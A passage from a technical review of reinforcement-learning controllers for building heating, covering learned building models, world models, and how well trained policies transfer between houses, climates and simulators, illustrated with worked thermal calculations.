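| Before installation | All nine | Temperature error plus λ times action error | 29 days of hourly records |
| Every midnight, first | Six building parameters | Temperature error | The past day |
| Every midnight, second | Three cost weights | Estimated reward of the plan | The predicted next 24 hours |

Mulayim and colleagues kept the reward separate from the planner's quadratic objective, which is easy to optimise but does not describe what they wanted. The reward charges $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, $0.80 per kilowatt of the highest planned power, and $3 per kelvin-hour of deviation from the setpoint. Each night, an update changes the objective's weights so that the plan scores better on this reward. The score uses predicted temperatures, so an error in the building model can also push the weights in the wrong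 direction.

The 29 days of records amount to 696 transitions. Each learner in the simulated Brussels house had about 430 times as much building time. Ibex-RL therefore used far less data than model-free learning, but about as much as MPC, which used about a month of data in the Indiana house. Ibex-RL's advantage over MPC was in labour. For another house, Mulayim and colleagues estimate that the control work would take two engineer-days with Ibex-RL and five with MPC, and that installing and commissioning the instruments would take four more days with either.

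Ibex-RL then ran the house for a month in early 2025 and saved about as much energy as MPC, but the rooms were colder. The cost weights changed sensibly, with the weight on comfort rising and the penalty on the heat pump falling almost to zero, while the penalty on the less efficient backup heater stayed much higher. The reward uses the same electricity price for both devices, so the gap between their penalties came partly from imitating an old controller that had rarely used the backup heater.

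### Why imitation and identification need different data

The building parameters were not learned as well. With λ set to 1,000, an error of 0.1 kW in heating power counts as much in the formula as an error of about 3 K in temperature. Mulayim and colleagues wanted a safe start, so they chose the setting that copied the old controller most closely, with an error of 0.11 kW. The temperature error in validation was 0.64 K, compared with 0.41 K for the MPC's model, though the two errors were measured in different winters. With other settings, the model predicted temperature better but badly underestimated how much the heating warmed the house.

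Mulayim and colleagues describe the fitted parameters as similar to those of the MPC, but some differ considerably. The learned R_out is 1.07 K/kW, about half the MPC's 2.04, so the modelled house loses heat to the outdoors almost twice as fast. The learned model also puts the building's mass at 26.25 °C, versus 20.6 °C in the MPC's model. With the room at 20 °C, mass at that temperature would supply a constant 5.8 kW of heat, which offsets much of the additional loss. Two large errors can partly cancel on ordinary days but still cause poor predictions on unusual ones.

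The underlying problem is that the two terms in the loss need different data, since identifying the building requires unusual inputs while imitation requires ordinary operation. If a thermostat holds the one-zone house at exactly 20 °C, dT/dt is always zero, and any value of C fits the records equally well. One night with the heating off would reveal C. But the old controller would not normally turn the heating off, so a policy trained to imitate that night would learn unwanted behavior.

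Mulayim and colleagues knowingly favoured imitation. The MPC's training data included periods when the setpoint had been lowered, while Ibex-RL's did not. They also avoided deliberate disturbances after installation, to keep the comparison with MPC fair, so the nightly updates had little new information to correct the model. During these updates, the solar area A became negative, which meant that sunshine cooled the house in the learned model.

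A mismatch between planned and actual heating probably made this worse. Ibex-RL planned heating power but could only send a setpoint to the thermostat, which had its own sensor and often stopped the heat pump early. Suppose the planner expects 6 kW for an hour in the one-zone house at 0 °C outdoors, but the heat pump delivers only half that heat. The house cools by 0.1 K instead of warming by 0.2 K. If this happens mostly on sunny afternoons, a negative solar term will improve the fit. Mulayim and colleagues suspect that the wrong value kept the controller from using solar heat well, though they did not test this. A lower limit of zero on A would rule out the impossible negative value but would not supply the missing information.

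Online learning also depends on reliable records. Failures in outside software and measurement systems interrupted the trial five times, for about seven days in total. If a setpoint command doesn't reach the thermostat, the log pairs an action that never happened with the temperature that followed. Mulayim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before the controller learns from the result.

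They also propose avoiding the conflict by fitting a model of the building to varied data and tuning the cost weights separately, testing them on past weather with the intended reward. The policy would no longer have to imitate anything, but it might not learn useful behavior such as avoiding the backup heater. Engineers would have to add that behavior to the reward by hand.

### Guidance from rules and rough models

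Engineers often know such habits already. In a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*, Xu and colleagues speed up online learning by combining three sources of guidance: simplified physical models, historical data processed with offline reinforcement learning, and fixed rules. Each can make up for a weakness in the others. In the one-zone house, a model with a rough UA value would narrow the heat pump's restart time to between 01:00 and 03:00, logged data would cover the house's behavior around 20 °C, and a rule could prohibit indoor temperatures below 18 °C. The policy would then need real experience mainly to refine the restart time, rather than to learn that preheating works.

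The guidance can be inaccurate as long as the policy can eventually depart from it. If it can't, a bad rule or a wrong loss coefficient permanently limits performance. As Mulayim and colleagues point out, the method has been tested only in simulation, so its training savings can't yet be stated as a number of days in an occupied building.

### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what the controller will observe next. It needs no equations for the building, but its errors build up when it predicts many steps ahead. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) limit this problem in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* by having the model predict temperature and occupancy over only the next few steps, assuming every setting stays as it is.

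Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-zone office in Hebei, China, calibrated with data from the real building. Each zone has a fan with four modes, which gives 16,384 combinations. They first trained the world model on simulated runs in which the settings stay fixed during the period it predicts. They then froze it and trained a critic that scores each fan's four modes separately, so it computes only 28 scores. The critic takes the forecast as one of its inputs and effectively compares each change with leaving the fan alone.

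The forecast also shortens the wait for delayed rewards. After each action a_t, the world model predicts the next few observations with that action held, and a fixed formula turns them into predicted rewards r̂. The critic then learns from targets of the form

r_t + γ r̂_{t+1} + … + γ^{h−1} r̂_{t+h−1} + γ^h V(ô_{t+h}),

where r_t is the reward actually received and V is the estimated value of the predicted observation h steps ahead. Yang and colleagues average over several values of h. One update can therefore carry information back over several steps, instead of one step at a time. The longest forecast they tested was two hours, though. In the one-zone house, that would not connect heating at 02:00 with comfort at 07:00, so the critic would still have to learn the rest.

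Yang and colleagues report that, when the reward penalised changes in fan mode, their method used 11.2% less energy and produced 44.2% less discomfort (measured by PPD) and 47.3% less fan switching than the best competing method on each measure. Without the penalty, the advantages were about 8%, 28% and 18%. The penalty barely changed their method's energy use or comfort but made most of the competing methods worse, which partly explains the larger advantages.

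One competitor, an MPC that used the same world model, used 14% more energy than the new method without the penalty. This may not be a fair test of planning, because a model trained on fixed settings is poorly suited to comparing plans that change them. Removing the multi-step targets while keeping the switching penalty raised energy use by only 2.6%, which suggests that most of the gain came from other parts of the design.

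The evidence for faster learning is training curves averaged over three random seeds, with no estimate of the steps or days saved. Both the world model and the policy trained on simulated data, so the method still relies on a calibrated simulator, and how much data it needs from a real building has not been measured. The world model stays frozen while the policy learns, so a change to the equipment could make the model's forecasts wrong until it is retrained.

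## Why does a controller trained on one building fail in another?

Training fits a controller's policy to one building's heat losses, HVAC plant, sensors, weather and occupants, and the same commands have different effects in a building where these differ. Goldfeder and colleagues give two reasons why most controllers work well only in the building they were made for. Developers tie the controllers to a particular management system, HVAC layout, weather pattern and way of labelling data. They also usually train them on a single building, because data from many buildings is scarce.

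### One start time, five houses

Suppose the occupants of the one-zone house are away for the weekend and the controls hold it at 19 °C. It is 0 °C outdoors, and the house should be at 20 °C by 07:00 on Monday. With the heat pump at its full output Q_max, the house's equation becomes

dT/dt = (T_max − T)/τ, where τ = C/UA and T_max = T_out + Q_max/UA.

Here τ is the 50-hour time constant, and T_max is the temperature the house would eventually reach at full power, 0 + 6/0.2 = 30 °C. Warming from T₀ to T₁ takes

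t = τ ln[(T_max − T₀)/(T_max − T₁)] = 50 × ln(11/10) ≈ 4.8 hours,

so a well-trained policy starts heating at about 02:15.

Now put the same policy in a house with concrete floors and twice the heat capacity, C = 20 kWh/K. The time constant doubles to 100 hours, and the same start brings the house to only 19.5 °C by 07:00. The policy can't correct the error on the way. At 04:00 the thermostat reads 19.2 °C instead of 19.4 °C, but the heat pump is already at full power. Other changes produce nearly the same shortfall:

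| House | Temperature at 07:00 | Reaches 20 °C at about |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 20.0 °C | 07:00 |
| Heat capacity doubled to 20 kWh/K | 19.5 °C | 11:45 |
| Heat loss coefficient up from 0.2 to 0.25 kW/K | 19.6 °C | 11:10 |
| Heat pump of 5 kW instead of 6 kW | 19.5 °C | 11:20 |
| −5 °C outdoors instead of 0 °C | 19.5 °C | 11:20 |

Doubling the heat capacity reduces the warming by half a degree, but making the heat pump only one-sixth smaller reduces it by almost as much. The house loses 4 kW at 20 °C, so cutting the heat pump's output from 6 kW to 5 kW halves the surplus heat that warms the house. Of the four changes, the controller normally observes only the outdoor temperature, and a policy trained in a mild climate may not have been trained at −5 °C.

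The effects of a mismatch sometimes cancel out. If the heavier house starts an ordinary night at 20 °C, with the heat pump off from 23:00 to 01:50, it cools half as fast and then warms half as fast, so it still reaches 20 °C on time, to within 0.03 K. A trial on weekday nights could therefore look like a successful transfer until the first Monday morning. A lighter house, with C = 5 kWh/K, would instead be warm earlier than needed, at about 04:35, which wastes some energy but keeps the occupants comfortable.

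### People, sensors and commands

Occupants also heat the building. A person sitting still gives off roughly 100 W, so a family of five adds about 0.5 kW, a quarter of the 2 kW surplus in the example. A policy trained with the family at home will start heating too late when the house is empty.

Occupants also react to the controller. Underfloor heating responds slowly, and Manjavacas and colleagues warn that people who feel no change may adjust the setpoint repeatedly. They advised the Madrid household about this but found it hard to get people to follow the advice consistently. The setpoint changes in training were random, so they did not expose the controller to this kind of reaction.

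Sensors with the same name can measure different things in different buildings. If the new building's thermostat hangs near a warm pipe and reads 0.5 K too high, a policy with a 20 °C target will hold the room at 19.5 °C. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an installation without heat meters in individual rooms, which estimates each room's share of the total heat from the size of its inlet pipe. A policy trained on metered heat would receive a number with the same label and units but different errors.

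The same command can also have different effects in different buildings. An output of 1.0 means 6 kW from one heat pump and 5 kW from another. The reward's effect can change too, since an energy weight that works in one building may lead a policy to sacrifice comfort in another.

### When the network does not fit

Sometimes a policy cannot run in the new building at all. The first layer of a standard network computes

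h = tanh(W o + b),

where o is the list of observations, b is a list of learned offsets and W is a table of learned weights with one column per observation. In Building2Building, a small office supplies 13 observations and has 10 settings. With the 256 units per layer that Taboga and colleagues used for PPO, W has 256 × 13 = 3,328 weights. A medium office supplies 25 observations, so 12 of them have no weights to multiply. It also has 36 settings, while the network's last layer produces only 10 numbers.

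A much smaller change to a building is enough to break its connection with the controller. In Goldfeder and colleagues' contest, a building with K air-handling units and V zones has 3K + 2 + 2V continuous settings and K + 1 switches. Two units and 15 zones give the 38 settings and three switches described earlier. Dividing one zone in two raises the number of settings to 40. Adding a third air-handling unit instead raises it to 41 and the number of switches to four.

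Padding the shorter observation lists with zeros makes all the lists the same length. Taboga and colleagues padded each house's observations to 20 numbers because the number of unheated spaces varies. But padding doesn't ensure that each position means the same thing in every building. If an installer lists the living room and bedroom temperatures in the wrong order, the policy heats the bedroom when the living room gets cold. The living room stays cold, so the policy sends even more heat to the bedroom. Some newer networks avoid the fixed size by processing each zone separately with shared weights, but they still need a correct mapping between sensors and dampers.

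### One hundred houses

Taboga and colleagues isolated the thermal part of the problem with simulated single-zone houses based on Québec's housing stock. All the houses have two controls and lie in one climate zone. The task was to hold 21 °C through a 90-day winter, with no penalty for energy use. The team trained three kinds of policy with PPO and compared them on 100 test houses:

- **Specialists:** 100 separate policies, each trained on the test house where it would run.
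- **General policy:** one policy that moved to a newly drawn training house after every simulated winter and never trained on the test houses.
- **General policy with building data:** the same arrangement, with five additional inputs: the floor area, the construction year, and the numbers of warm-up phases, actuators and units.

Each policy trained for 4 million five-minute steps, or about 154 winters. The team trained both general policies with nine random seeds. The specialists had the best median score by a substantial margin. The general policy with building data came second, and the one without it came last.

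Specialist and general policies trained for the same number of steps, but a specialist spent 154 winters in one house, while a general policy usually spent one winter in each house it drew and could train in at most about 160 of the 900 available houses. Longer training on more houses might narrow the gap between them, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss is unavoidable. It does show that the gap exists on a winter task that PPO handles well when trained separately for each house.

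The benefit of the building data is surprising given how rough the data was. Floor area is a rough guide to heat capacity, and construction year to insulation, but one house can have timber floors while another of the same size and age has concrete. In the worked example, that difference could change C from 10 to 20. The number of actuators probably added little, since every house had the same two controls.

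### The houses behind the median

All three kinds of policy could generally keep the temperature near 21 °C. The specialists did so consistently, but both general policies had a long tail of poor results and failed to transfer to a few of the 100 houses.

A median cannot reveal such failures. With 100 houses, it depends only on the middle two scores, so the 49 worst houses could get much colder without changing it. A mean dilutes the failures, as it does with the zones of a single building. If one house stays 3 K too cold for all 90 days, it accumulates 6,480 K h of discomfort, but the average deviation across the 100 houses rises by only 0.03 K.

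An average across homes is a poor guide to whether a controller is fit to install, because each family is affected only by how it performs in their own home. A landlord may still reasonably use the average to estimate the total energy bill. If 3% of transfers failed across 10,000 homes, 300 households would have badly controlled heating. Taboga and colleagues do not identify what the failed houses had in common, so installers could not use their results to screen out risky homes in advance. They would have to monitor every home or keep a conventional controller ready to take over.

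### Moving a policy to another climate

In their 2024 comparison, Manjavacas and colleagues kept the building, equipment and sensors the same and changed only the weather. They trained SAC on the five-zone office in three climates: cool in Washington, mixed in New York and hot in Arizona. They then tested each policy in all three. The mean rewards were as follows, with values closer to zero being better:

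| Tested in | Trained in Washington | Trained in New York | Trained in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | −0.226 | −0.251 | −0.258 |
| New York | −0.361 | −0.344 | −0.366 |
| Arizona | −0.482 | −0.460 | −0.454 |

The local policy performed best in every climate. The New York policy did only 1% worse than the local one in Arizona, while the Arizona policy did 14% worse than the local one in Washington. Every policy scored best in Washington, probably because the office is easier or cheaper to condition there, so scores are comparable only within a row.

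Manjavacas and colleagues doubt whether reward differences of a few hundredths matter. The reward combines power and temperature, so a loss of 0.03 could mean higher bills, colder rooms or both. The differences are much larger than the variation between evaluation runs, but with only one training seed, the smaller ones could still be due to chance.

The losses may also be small because the policy adjusted only the heating and cooling setpoints, and the existing control loops tracked them. A setpoint of 21 °C means much the same in Arizona and New York, but a valve position or fan speed that suits one climate may be badly wrong in another.

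Training in several climates one after another did not solve the problem. SAC trained in Washington, then New York, then Arizona did worse than the local policy in all three, and came closest in Arizona, where it had trained last. Reversing the order improved the policy in Washington, where it beat the local one, but made it worse in the other two climates. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned before. Retraining one policy for each new building could therefore make it worse in the old ones.

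### What simulators get wrong

A policy trained in simulation has to transfer even to the building it was designed for, because no simulator matches a real building exactly. Training can magnify the simulator's errors, since the policy learns to favor actions that work better in simulation than in the building. For example, if the simulator fixes the heat pump's coefficient of performance (COP) at 3, the policy can't learn that a real heat pump is least efficient in the coldest hour of the night, and may schedule heating then.

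Jang and colleagues estimated the effect by training policies in a simulation with hourly steps and testing them in one with 15-minute steps. Across six weather conditions, including a humid heatwave and a cold snap, ordinary PPO's reward fell by 8.5% on average. Their method of searching for difficult training weather reduced the loss to 3.1%. The rule-based controller lost little or nothing, but PPO still had the higher reward. Both simulations used EnergyPlus and the same five-zone building, so the test didn't include faulty sensors, wrong floor plans or real occupants, and the loss in a real building could easily be larger.

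The Madrid house had several of these problems. Smart relays operated the floor-heating valves over Wi-Fi, but such controls usually sit in a metal cabinet that weakens the signal. If a relay lost its connection, the valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later. The valves also took one or two minutes to move, whereas the simulated ones moved instantly, but this hardly mattered with half-hour decisions. Sunshine through the large glass front of the living room was a bigger problem. It pushed temperatures above the comfort band even with the valves closed, and the digital twin could not reproduce all of this heat.

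Manjavacas and colleagues also examined the policy in the digital twin using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. Indoor temperature, humidity, and the time and date had the most influence. The influence of humidity is surprising because the reward did not include it and it has little direct effect on how much heat a room needs. The policy may have used humidity as a proxy for something else, such as the season or whether people were at home. Such a proxy stops working when its relationship to what it stands for changes, and indoor humidity was one of the readings that differed most between the simulator and the house.

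The policy still mostly kept the rooms within their limits. However, the trial covered only 13 mild spring days and had no comparison controller, so how much these mismatches hurt performance is unknown.

### Does shared physics make buildings easier?

Buildings should arguably be easier to generalise over than most control tasks. Heat always flows from warm to cold, and more heating never makes a room colder. In the one-zone model, a cottage and a warehouse with the same τ and T_max warm up in exactly the same way, so a policy would need only those two numbers to time its heating. A controller also usually has time to correct a mistake, because a house's temperature drifts by a few tenths of a degree an hour, whereas a walking robot with a wrong estimate of its own weight can fall within a second.

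Goldfeder and colleagues call their contest tractable partly because of this shared physics. Taboga and colleagues consider buildings ideal for studying generalisation because buildings share the same physics but have different equipment. Neither team compares buildings with robots or other systems, so the claim that buildings are easier remains untested.

The pilot study in the simulated Stockholm house offers some support for the physics argument. Manjavacas and colleagues tested a trained TQC policy, without retraining it, on altered versions of the house. They tripled the air leakage in some versions, fitted windows that lost up to four times as much heat in others, and aged the building materials. The average comfort violation stayed close to 0.1 °C in most versions and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst. Energy use rose every time, but a leakier house needs more heat under any controller.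 Without a policy trained on each altered house, there is no way to tell how much of the increase was waste. The test was also favourable to the physics argument because the rooms, equipment and sensors stayed the same.

Conventional rules don't transfer perfectly either. Goldfeder and colleagues supply four hand-written controllers with their contest, and none is best everywhere. The most elaborate, which adjusts the hot water to demand, usually performs best, but a fixed setpoint does better in hot and humid weather. It is therefore normal for any controller to lose some performance when it is moved to another building. But a simple feedback loop has no learned start time to get wrong, and it keeps heating until the room is warm.

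Shared physics helps a policy only if its inputs distinguish one building from another, and current readings may not. On the Sunday evening in the worked example, the houses with C = 10 and C = 20 are both held at 19 °C by 3.8 kW of heat, with the same outdoor temperature. Their observations are identical, but the lighter house should start heating at about 02:15 on Monday and the heavier one at about 21:30 on Sunday. A policy that uses only the current observation must choose the same action in both houses, so it will be wrong in at least one of them however long it trains. To tell them apart, it needs a measurement of the heat capacity or a record of how the temperature changed on earlier days.

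## How far do transfer methods close the gap?

A policy moved from the lighter Monday-morning house to the heavier one has to account for the new house's slower warming. Information about this can come from records of the house, further training in it, a written description, or a simulator built to match it. Transfer methods differ mainly in which of these they use, and therefore in what the new building's owner has to supply.

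### Splitting the policy in two

One early method keeps everything specific to a building in a separate network. In *One for Many*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) first tried copying a policy from a one-zone building into every zone of a larger one, which led to significant temperature violations. They then divided the controller into a front end and a building-specific back end. The front end takes a zone's temperature, the time, the weather and a three-day forecast, and picks a planned temperature change from a fixed list of ranges. The back end computes the airflows that would produce the planned changes.

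All zones share one front end, so it can transfer to a building with a different number of zones. This also keeps the network small, whereas a standard deep Q-network for 15 zones with five airflow levels each would need 5¹⁵ outputs, or about 30 billion.

Suppose the one-zone house is at 19 °C, it is 0 °C outdoors, and the front end requests a rise of 0.1 K over the next hour. The back end for the original house (C = 10 kWh/K) would set the heating to 4.8 kW, of which 3.8 kW covers the losses. The back end for the heavier house (C = 20 kWh/K) would set it to 5.8 kW. Because each back end accounts for its own house's heat capacity, the front end needs no information about it.

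The back end learns from records of the airflow the old controller used and how the temperature then changed. From these, the network learns to predict which airflow will produce a given temperature change. Xu and colleagues found that about two weeks of data from a simple on-off controller was enough. The owner of a new building can collect this data by running such a controller for two weeks, which uses some extra energy but keeps the rooms comfortable.

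The split handles differences in how much heat a given change needs, but not differences in timing. At full power, the original house warms by 0.22 K in the first hour and the heavier one by only 0.11 K, so a front end that has learned to wait until 02:15 will request a temperature rise that no back end can deliver in the heavier house. Data from two weeks of mild weather may also be of little use for January, and data from an on-off controller presumably include no intermediate airflows. The model also omits heat from occupants.

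Xu and colleagues report less training, lower energy costs and few temperature violations after transfers between buildings that differed in size, layout, materials and equipment. They claim that transfer worked across different weather only "in certain cases".

### Fine-tuning all or part of the network

Fine-tuning copies the old policy's weights and continues training in the new building. Huang, Assmuth and colleagues (2026), in *Trans-SAC*, compared several ways of doing this for heat pumps in ten simulated houses. The thermal models of the houses came from smart-thermostat data recorded in real North American homes. They trained SAC in house A until it stopped improving, then used the result in three ways to train a policy for each of the other nine:

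| What the new policy takes from house A | What training can change | Average episodes until learning levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole network | 214 |
| The old policy's suggested action, as an additional input | Whole network | 350 |
| All weights, with the lower layers frozen | Upper layers | 145 |
| All weights (Trans-SAC) | Whole network | 84 |

*Trans-SAC* reports a 4.2-times speed-up in its conclusion, but the baseline is the learner that received suggestions, which was slower than a learner with no help. The team estimates a speed-up of about 2.7 times over learning from scratch. The slower learning with suggestions also suggests that transfer can do harm, perhaps because a new learner has to find out when to ignore suggestions that suit a different house. The number of episodes varied a lot between houses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

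Freezing the lower layers assumes that they hold knowledge about heating that applies in every house. In house G, whose walls respond on a very different timescale from those of house A, the frozen version needed 594 episodes, nearly three times the average for learning from scratch. The full version, which retrains the whole network, needed 160. If the figures in the table are plain averages over the nine houses, the frozen version averaged about 89 episodes without house G and the full version about 75. Most of the full version's advantage therefore came from one unusual house. House G is still a good reason to prefer the full version, because an installer doesn't know in advance which houses are unusual.

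Huang and colleagues tried to predict which transfers would be difficult. They calculated the distance between two houses from their thermal time constants, with 90% of the weight on the constant for the outer walls. The correlation between this distance and the number of episodes Trans-SAC needed was 0.72, so distance accounts for about half of the variation across the nine houses. House J was almost as far from house A as house F was, but J needed 66 episodes and F needed 110.

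The distance was less useful for a policy that received no further training. In a pilot study, a policy was transferred to a similar house in the same climate zone, where it heated at the right times but often let the temperature drop below the 20 °C limit. In another fairly similar house from a different climate zone, it did not reliably keep the rooms comfortable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the change of climate, but they also say the weather input stayed the same. The heating system may be a better explanation, because the distance compares only time constants and can be small even if one house has a much weaker heat pump.

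Even 84 episodes is far too many for a real house. The weather file covers one heating season of 169 days, so if each episode runs through the whole file, 84 episodes would take 84 winters. That reading would fit the team's remark that learning from scratch takes millions of steps. The policies' starting rewards are probably the more useful result. New policies started at around −100,000, whereas transferred ones started at around −10, close to where fully trained policies ended up. The logarithmic scale makes differences of a factor of two or three hard to see, but a policy that starts near its final level could be usable long before it stops improving.

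### Two offices in Dübendorf

The difference between a good start and full retraining matters most when people are in the building. In *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers*, Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) moved a policy between two real offices of about 22 m² each, in the HiLo unit of a research building in Dübendorf, Switzerland. To their knowledge, they were the first to try this in a real building. Water pipes in the concrete ceiling heat both offices, and every five minutes the policy sets how far a valve opens.

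The two offices share a building, a climate and a heating method, and the policy receives the same 23 observations from each. They differ in their occupants, orientation and ventilation, and one has shades that adjust to the sun. The comfort band is 21–23 °C in the south-west office and 23–25 °C in the south-east one. Coraci and colleagues therefore gave the policy the distances to the two comfort limits instead of the temperature itself, so that it receives the same values when either room is half a degree too cold. The observations also include the temperatures 15 and 30 minutes earlier, which show how quickly the room is warming or cooling.

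The transfer had four steps:

1. The team trained SAC in a digital twin of the south-west office, over 20 simulated winters of 90 days each.
2. The policy ran the real south-west office for nine days in March 2024 and kept learning. Connection problems with the database limited the length of this trial.
3. The team copied its weights to a new policy for the south-east office and filled that policy's memory with 14 days of records from the office's rule-based controller, or 4,032 transitions.
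4. The new policy ran the south-east office from 3 to 26 April 2024 and continued to learn, but cautiously.

To protect what the policy had already learned, the team halved the learning rate, reduced the initial exploration and updated the network only once a day, with five small corrections each time. That makes about 120 corrections in 24 days, so the final policy was probably still close to the one it was copied from.

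Coraci and colleagues compared the controller with others in a digital twin of the south-east office, using the April weather. They excluded 13 and 14 April, when warm weather had switched the ceiling from heating to cooling.

| Controller, in the digital twin | Heating energy per day | Average size of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred policy | 2.81 kWh | 0.25 K |
| SAC without pre-training | 3.94 kWh | 0.57 K |
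| Existing rules (23–25 °C) | 3.55 kWh | 0.37 K |
| Tighter rules (23–24 °C) | 3.35 kWh | 0.42 K |
| PI loop at 23 °C | 2.98 kWh | 0.39 K |
| PI loop at 23.5 °C | 3.67 kWh | 0.35 K |
| PI loop at 24 °C | 4.78 kWh | 0.45 K |

The transferred policy's clearest advantage was over SAC without pre-training. Both had the same 14 days of records, but SAC without pre-training used 40% more energy and had violations more than twice as large. It also performed worse than most of the conventional controllers, so this trial supports transfer over training from scratch.

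The evidence for an advantage over ordinary controls is weaker. The published savings are 6% over the PI loop at 23 °C and 40% over the one at 24 °C, which kept the room warmer than necessary. The 6% saving is smaller than the twin's typical error in energy use, which was 9.6%. The twin's temperature was typically off by 0.92 K, several times the differences in the last column. That column also averages violations over only the time steps that had one, so it shows how far the room strayed from the band but not how often, and a room that is 0.2 K too cold all day scores better than one that is 0.5 K too cold for five minutes.

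Mild weather also limits the test, since the policy left the heating off entirely from the third day to the seventh. In the colder March trial, the policy sometimes left the south-west office unheated while it was occupied and below its lower limit. Once, it then heated the room after people had left, apparently to make up for the previous day. Coraci and colleagues attribute this to the ceiling's slow response, a kind of problem that two weeks of records from the new room may not solve.

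### Training on many buildings at once

Another approach is to train the policy on randomised buildings before deploying it in the new one. The walls, equipment and weather change between episodes, so the policy can't rely on one set of values. Taboga and colleagues argue that this reduces the need for an accurate model of each building, because the real building only has to resemble one in the training range.

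If the policy can't tell the buildings apart, it learns a compromise. Suppose half the training houses have a heat capacity of 10 kWh/K and should start heating at 02:15 on Monday, while the other half have 20 kWh/K and should start at 21:30 on Sunday. Starting at 02:15 everywhere leaves the heavier houses below 20 °C until 11:45, a shortfall of about 1.2 K h each. Starting at 21:30 everywhere warms the lighter houses almost five hours too soon and uses about 0.3 kWh of extra electricity in each. If the reward gives any serious weight to comfort, the policy will start early in all of them.

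A policy can avoid the compromise if its inputs identify the house. In the experiment with 100 Québec houses, adding five rough facts about each building to a policy's inputs closed only part of the gap, and neither of the general policies had a memory. An hour without heating would be enough to distinguish the two houses here, because at 19 °C the lighter one cools by 0.38 K in that time and the heavier one by 0.19 K. Taboga and colleagues mention methods that could use such evidence, including recurrent networks that store information about the current building, but they did not test any.

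Randomised training requires only that the new building's sensors and controls match those in training and that the building lie within the training range. But the general policies failed in a few of the 100 houses, and the five facts didn't prevent this.

### Reading a building as a graph

Transfer is easier between houses with two controls each than between buildings with different numbers of sensors and settings. To train one policy on such varied buildings, Taboga and colleagues describe each building as a graph, a set of connected nodes. Each thermal zone and each piece of equipment has its own node, and other nodes hold shared information such as the weather and the calendar. Every node has a type, and nodes of the same type have the same kinds of readings and settings in every building.

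The policy then processes a building in three stages:

- An encoder for each type turns the readings of a node into a list of numbers, which has the same length for all types.
- A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, updates each node's list using information from all the others.
- A decoder for each type turns the updated list into settings for that node.

For a node v of type t, with readings s_v, this amounts to

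i_v = e_t(s_v), o = trans(i), a_v = d_t(o_v),

where e_t is the encoder, d_t is the decoder, i and o are the collections of lists before and after the transformer, and a_v is the resulting action. A medium office simply has more nodes than a small one, so the policy needs no padding and no new weights.

Taboga and colleagues trained one such policy on four building types: stand-alone shops, fast-food restaurants, small offices and medium offices. It trained on one building of each type at a time and was regularly given new ones. The task was to follow a changing setpoint in winter, with no penalty for energy use. Training took 1 million five-minute steps, or about 9.5 years of building time in total across the four types. This was a fifth of the training that each single-building PPO policy in the same benchmark received.

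The policy could control 20 buildings it had not been trained on, and it beat the reactive controller in some of them. This is promising for so little training, but it doesn't show whether the policy would save energy or how much a policy trained in each of the 20 buildings would have gained. The benchmark includes harder tests, such as training on shops and then running warehouses, but Taboga and colleagues give no results for them.

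The graph solves the problem of size better than the problem of hidden heat capacity. In the equations above, the policy receives only the current readings, so two offices with identical readings but different walls would get identical settings. The equations leave out past temperatures, the connections between nodes, and the fixed facts that the benchmark can supply, such as the share of each wall taken up by windows.

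The method requires a correct list of the new building's zones and equipment, with each sensor attached to the right node. If a type of equipment never appeared in training, its encoder and decoder have no useful weights. This could happen in the benchmark's warehouses, which have baseboard heaters as well as air systems.

### From a digital twin to a house in Madrid

For the Madrid underfloor-heating project, Manjavacas and colleagues built a simulator for one house rather than preparing a policy for many buildings. The house has a basement and two upper floors, and an air-to-water heat pump supplies underfloor heating in seven zones. The controller sets the water temperature between 25 and 45 °C and opens or closes each zone's valve.

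In the Stockholm pilot study, the trained policy kept degraded versions of its house mostly comfortable, though it used more energy. Feedback probably explains much of this, because the policy can respond to a low room temperature by opening the valve or raising the water temperature, whatever the cause. The test is therefore better evidence about steady heat losses than about timing.

For Madrid, the team built a digital twin in EnergyPlus that included the house's shape, materials, heating system and occupants' habits. They trained four algorithms in it, and TQC gave the best balance of comfort and energy use. Over a full simulated winter, TQC kept most rooms within their temperature limits most of the time. The exception was one bedroom, which fell up to 2 K below its lower limit in the coldest months.

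The policy then ran the real house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 with its weights fixed. Manjavacas and colleagues accurately describe this as deployment without fine-tuning, but they had already used measurements from the house to correct the simulation and retrain the policy.

Temperatures stayed within the limits in almost every zone, though a bathroom and dressing area briefly exceeded its upper limit by less than 1 K. The policy kept the water at around 34 °C and left most valves open most of the time. The living room's valve moved the most because that room gets the most sun.

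The trial got further than many earlier projects. It shows that the chain from sensors to cloud software to valves can work in an occupied house, and that a policy trained only in simulation can run it in mild weather without making the rooms uncomfortable.

The Madrid results can't show that the policy saved energy, because no other controller ran under comparable conditions. A simpler controller might have done just as well. In one version of the Stockholm study, the policy moved only the valves while the water stayed at a constant 35 °C, which is close to what the Madrid policy ended up doing. Manjavacas and colleagues write that they had established the savings over conventional controllers in the digital twin, but the simulation results they report only compare learning algorithms with one another.

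The trial also provides little evidence about winter, because it took place in spring and the cold bedroom in the simulation was a problem in the coldest months. Rare faults are hard to rule out in 13 days. Even if a serious failure had a 20% chance of occurring each day, independently of other days, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none during the trial.

Manjavacas and colleagues say they ran no comparison because heat stored in the floor carries over when one controller replaces another, and the weather and the occupants' behaviour change in the meantime. They plan longer trials over several heating seasons, with conventional controllers for comparison.

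A digital twin requires more work at each new building than any of the other methods. Each house needs its own modelling, sensor installation and corrections, although the experience from Madrid should make them quicker.

### The Smart Buildings Challenge

These studies use different buildings, tasks and baselines, so their results can't be ranked. Goldfeder and colleagues organise the 2026 Smart Buildings Challenge to provide a common test. Entrants train on six simulated offices, and the organisers then run each entry in six unseen ones under weather from five unseen stations, for 30 test runs of 30 days each. They keep the test buildings and weather secret until the contest ends.

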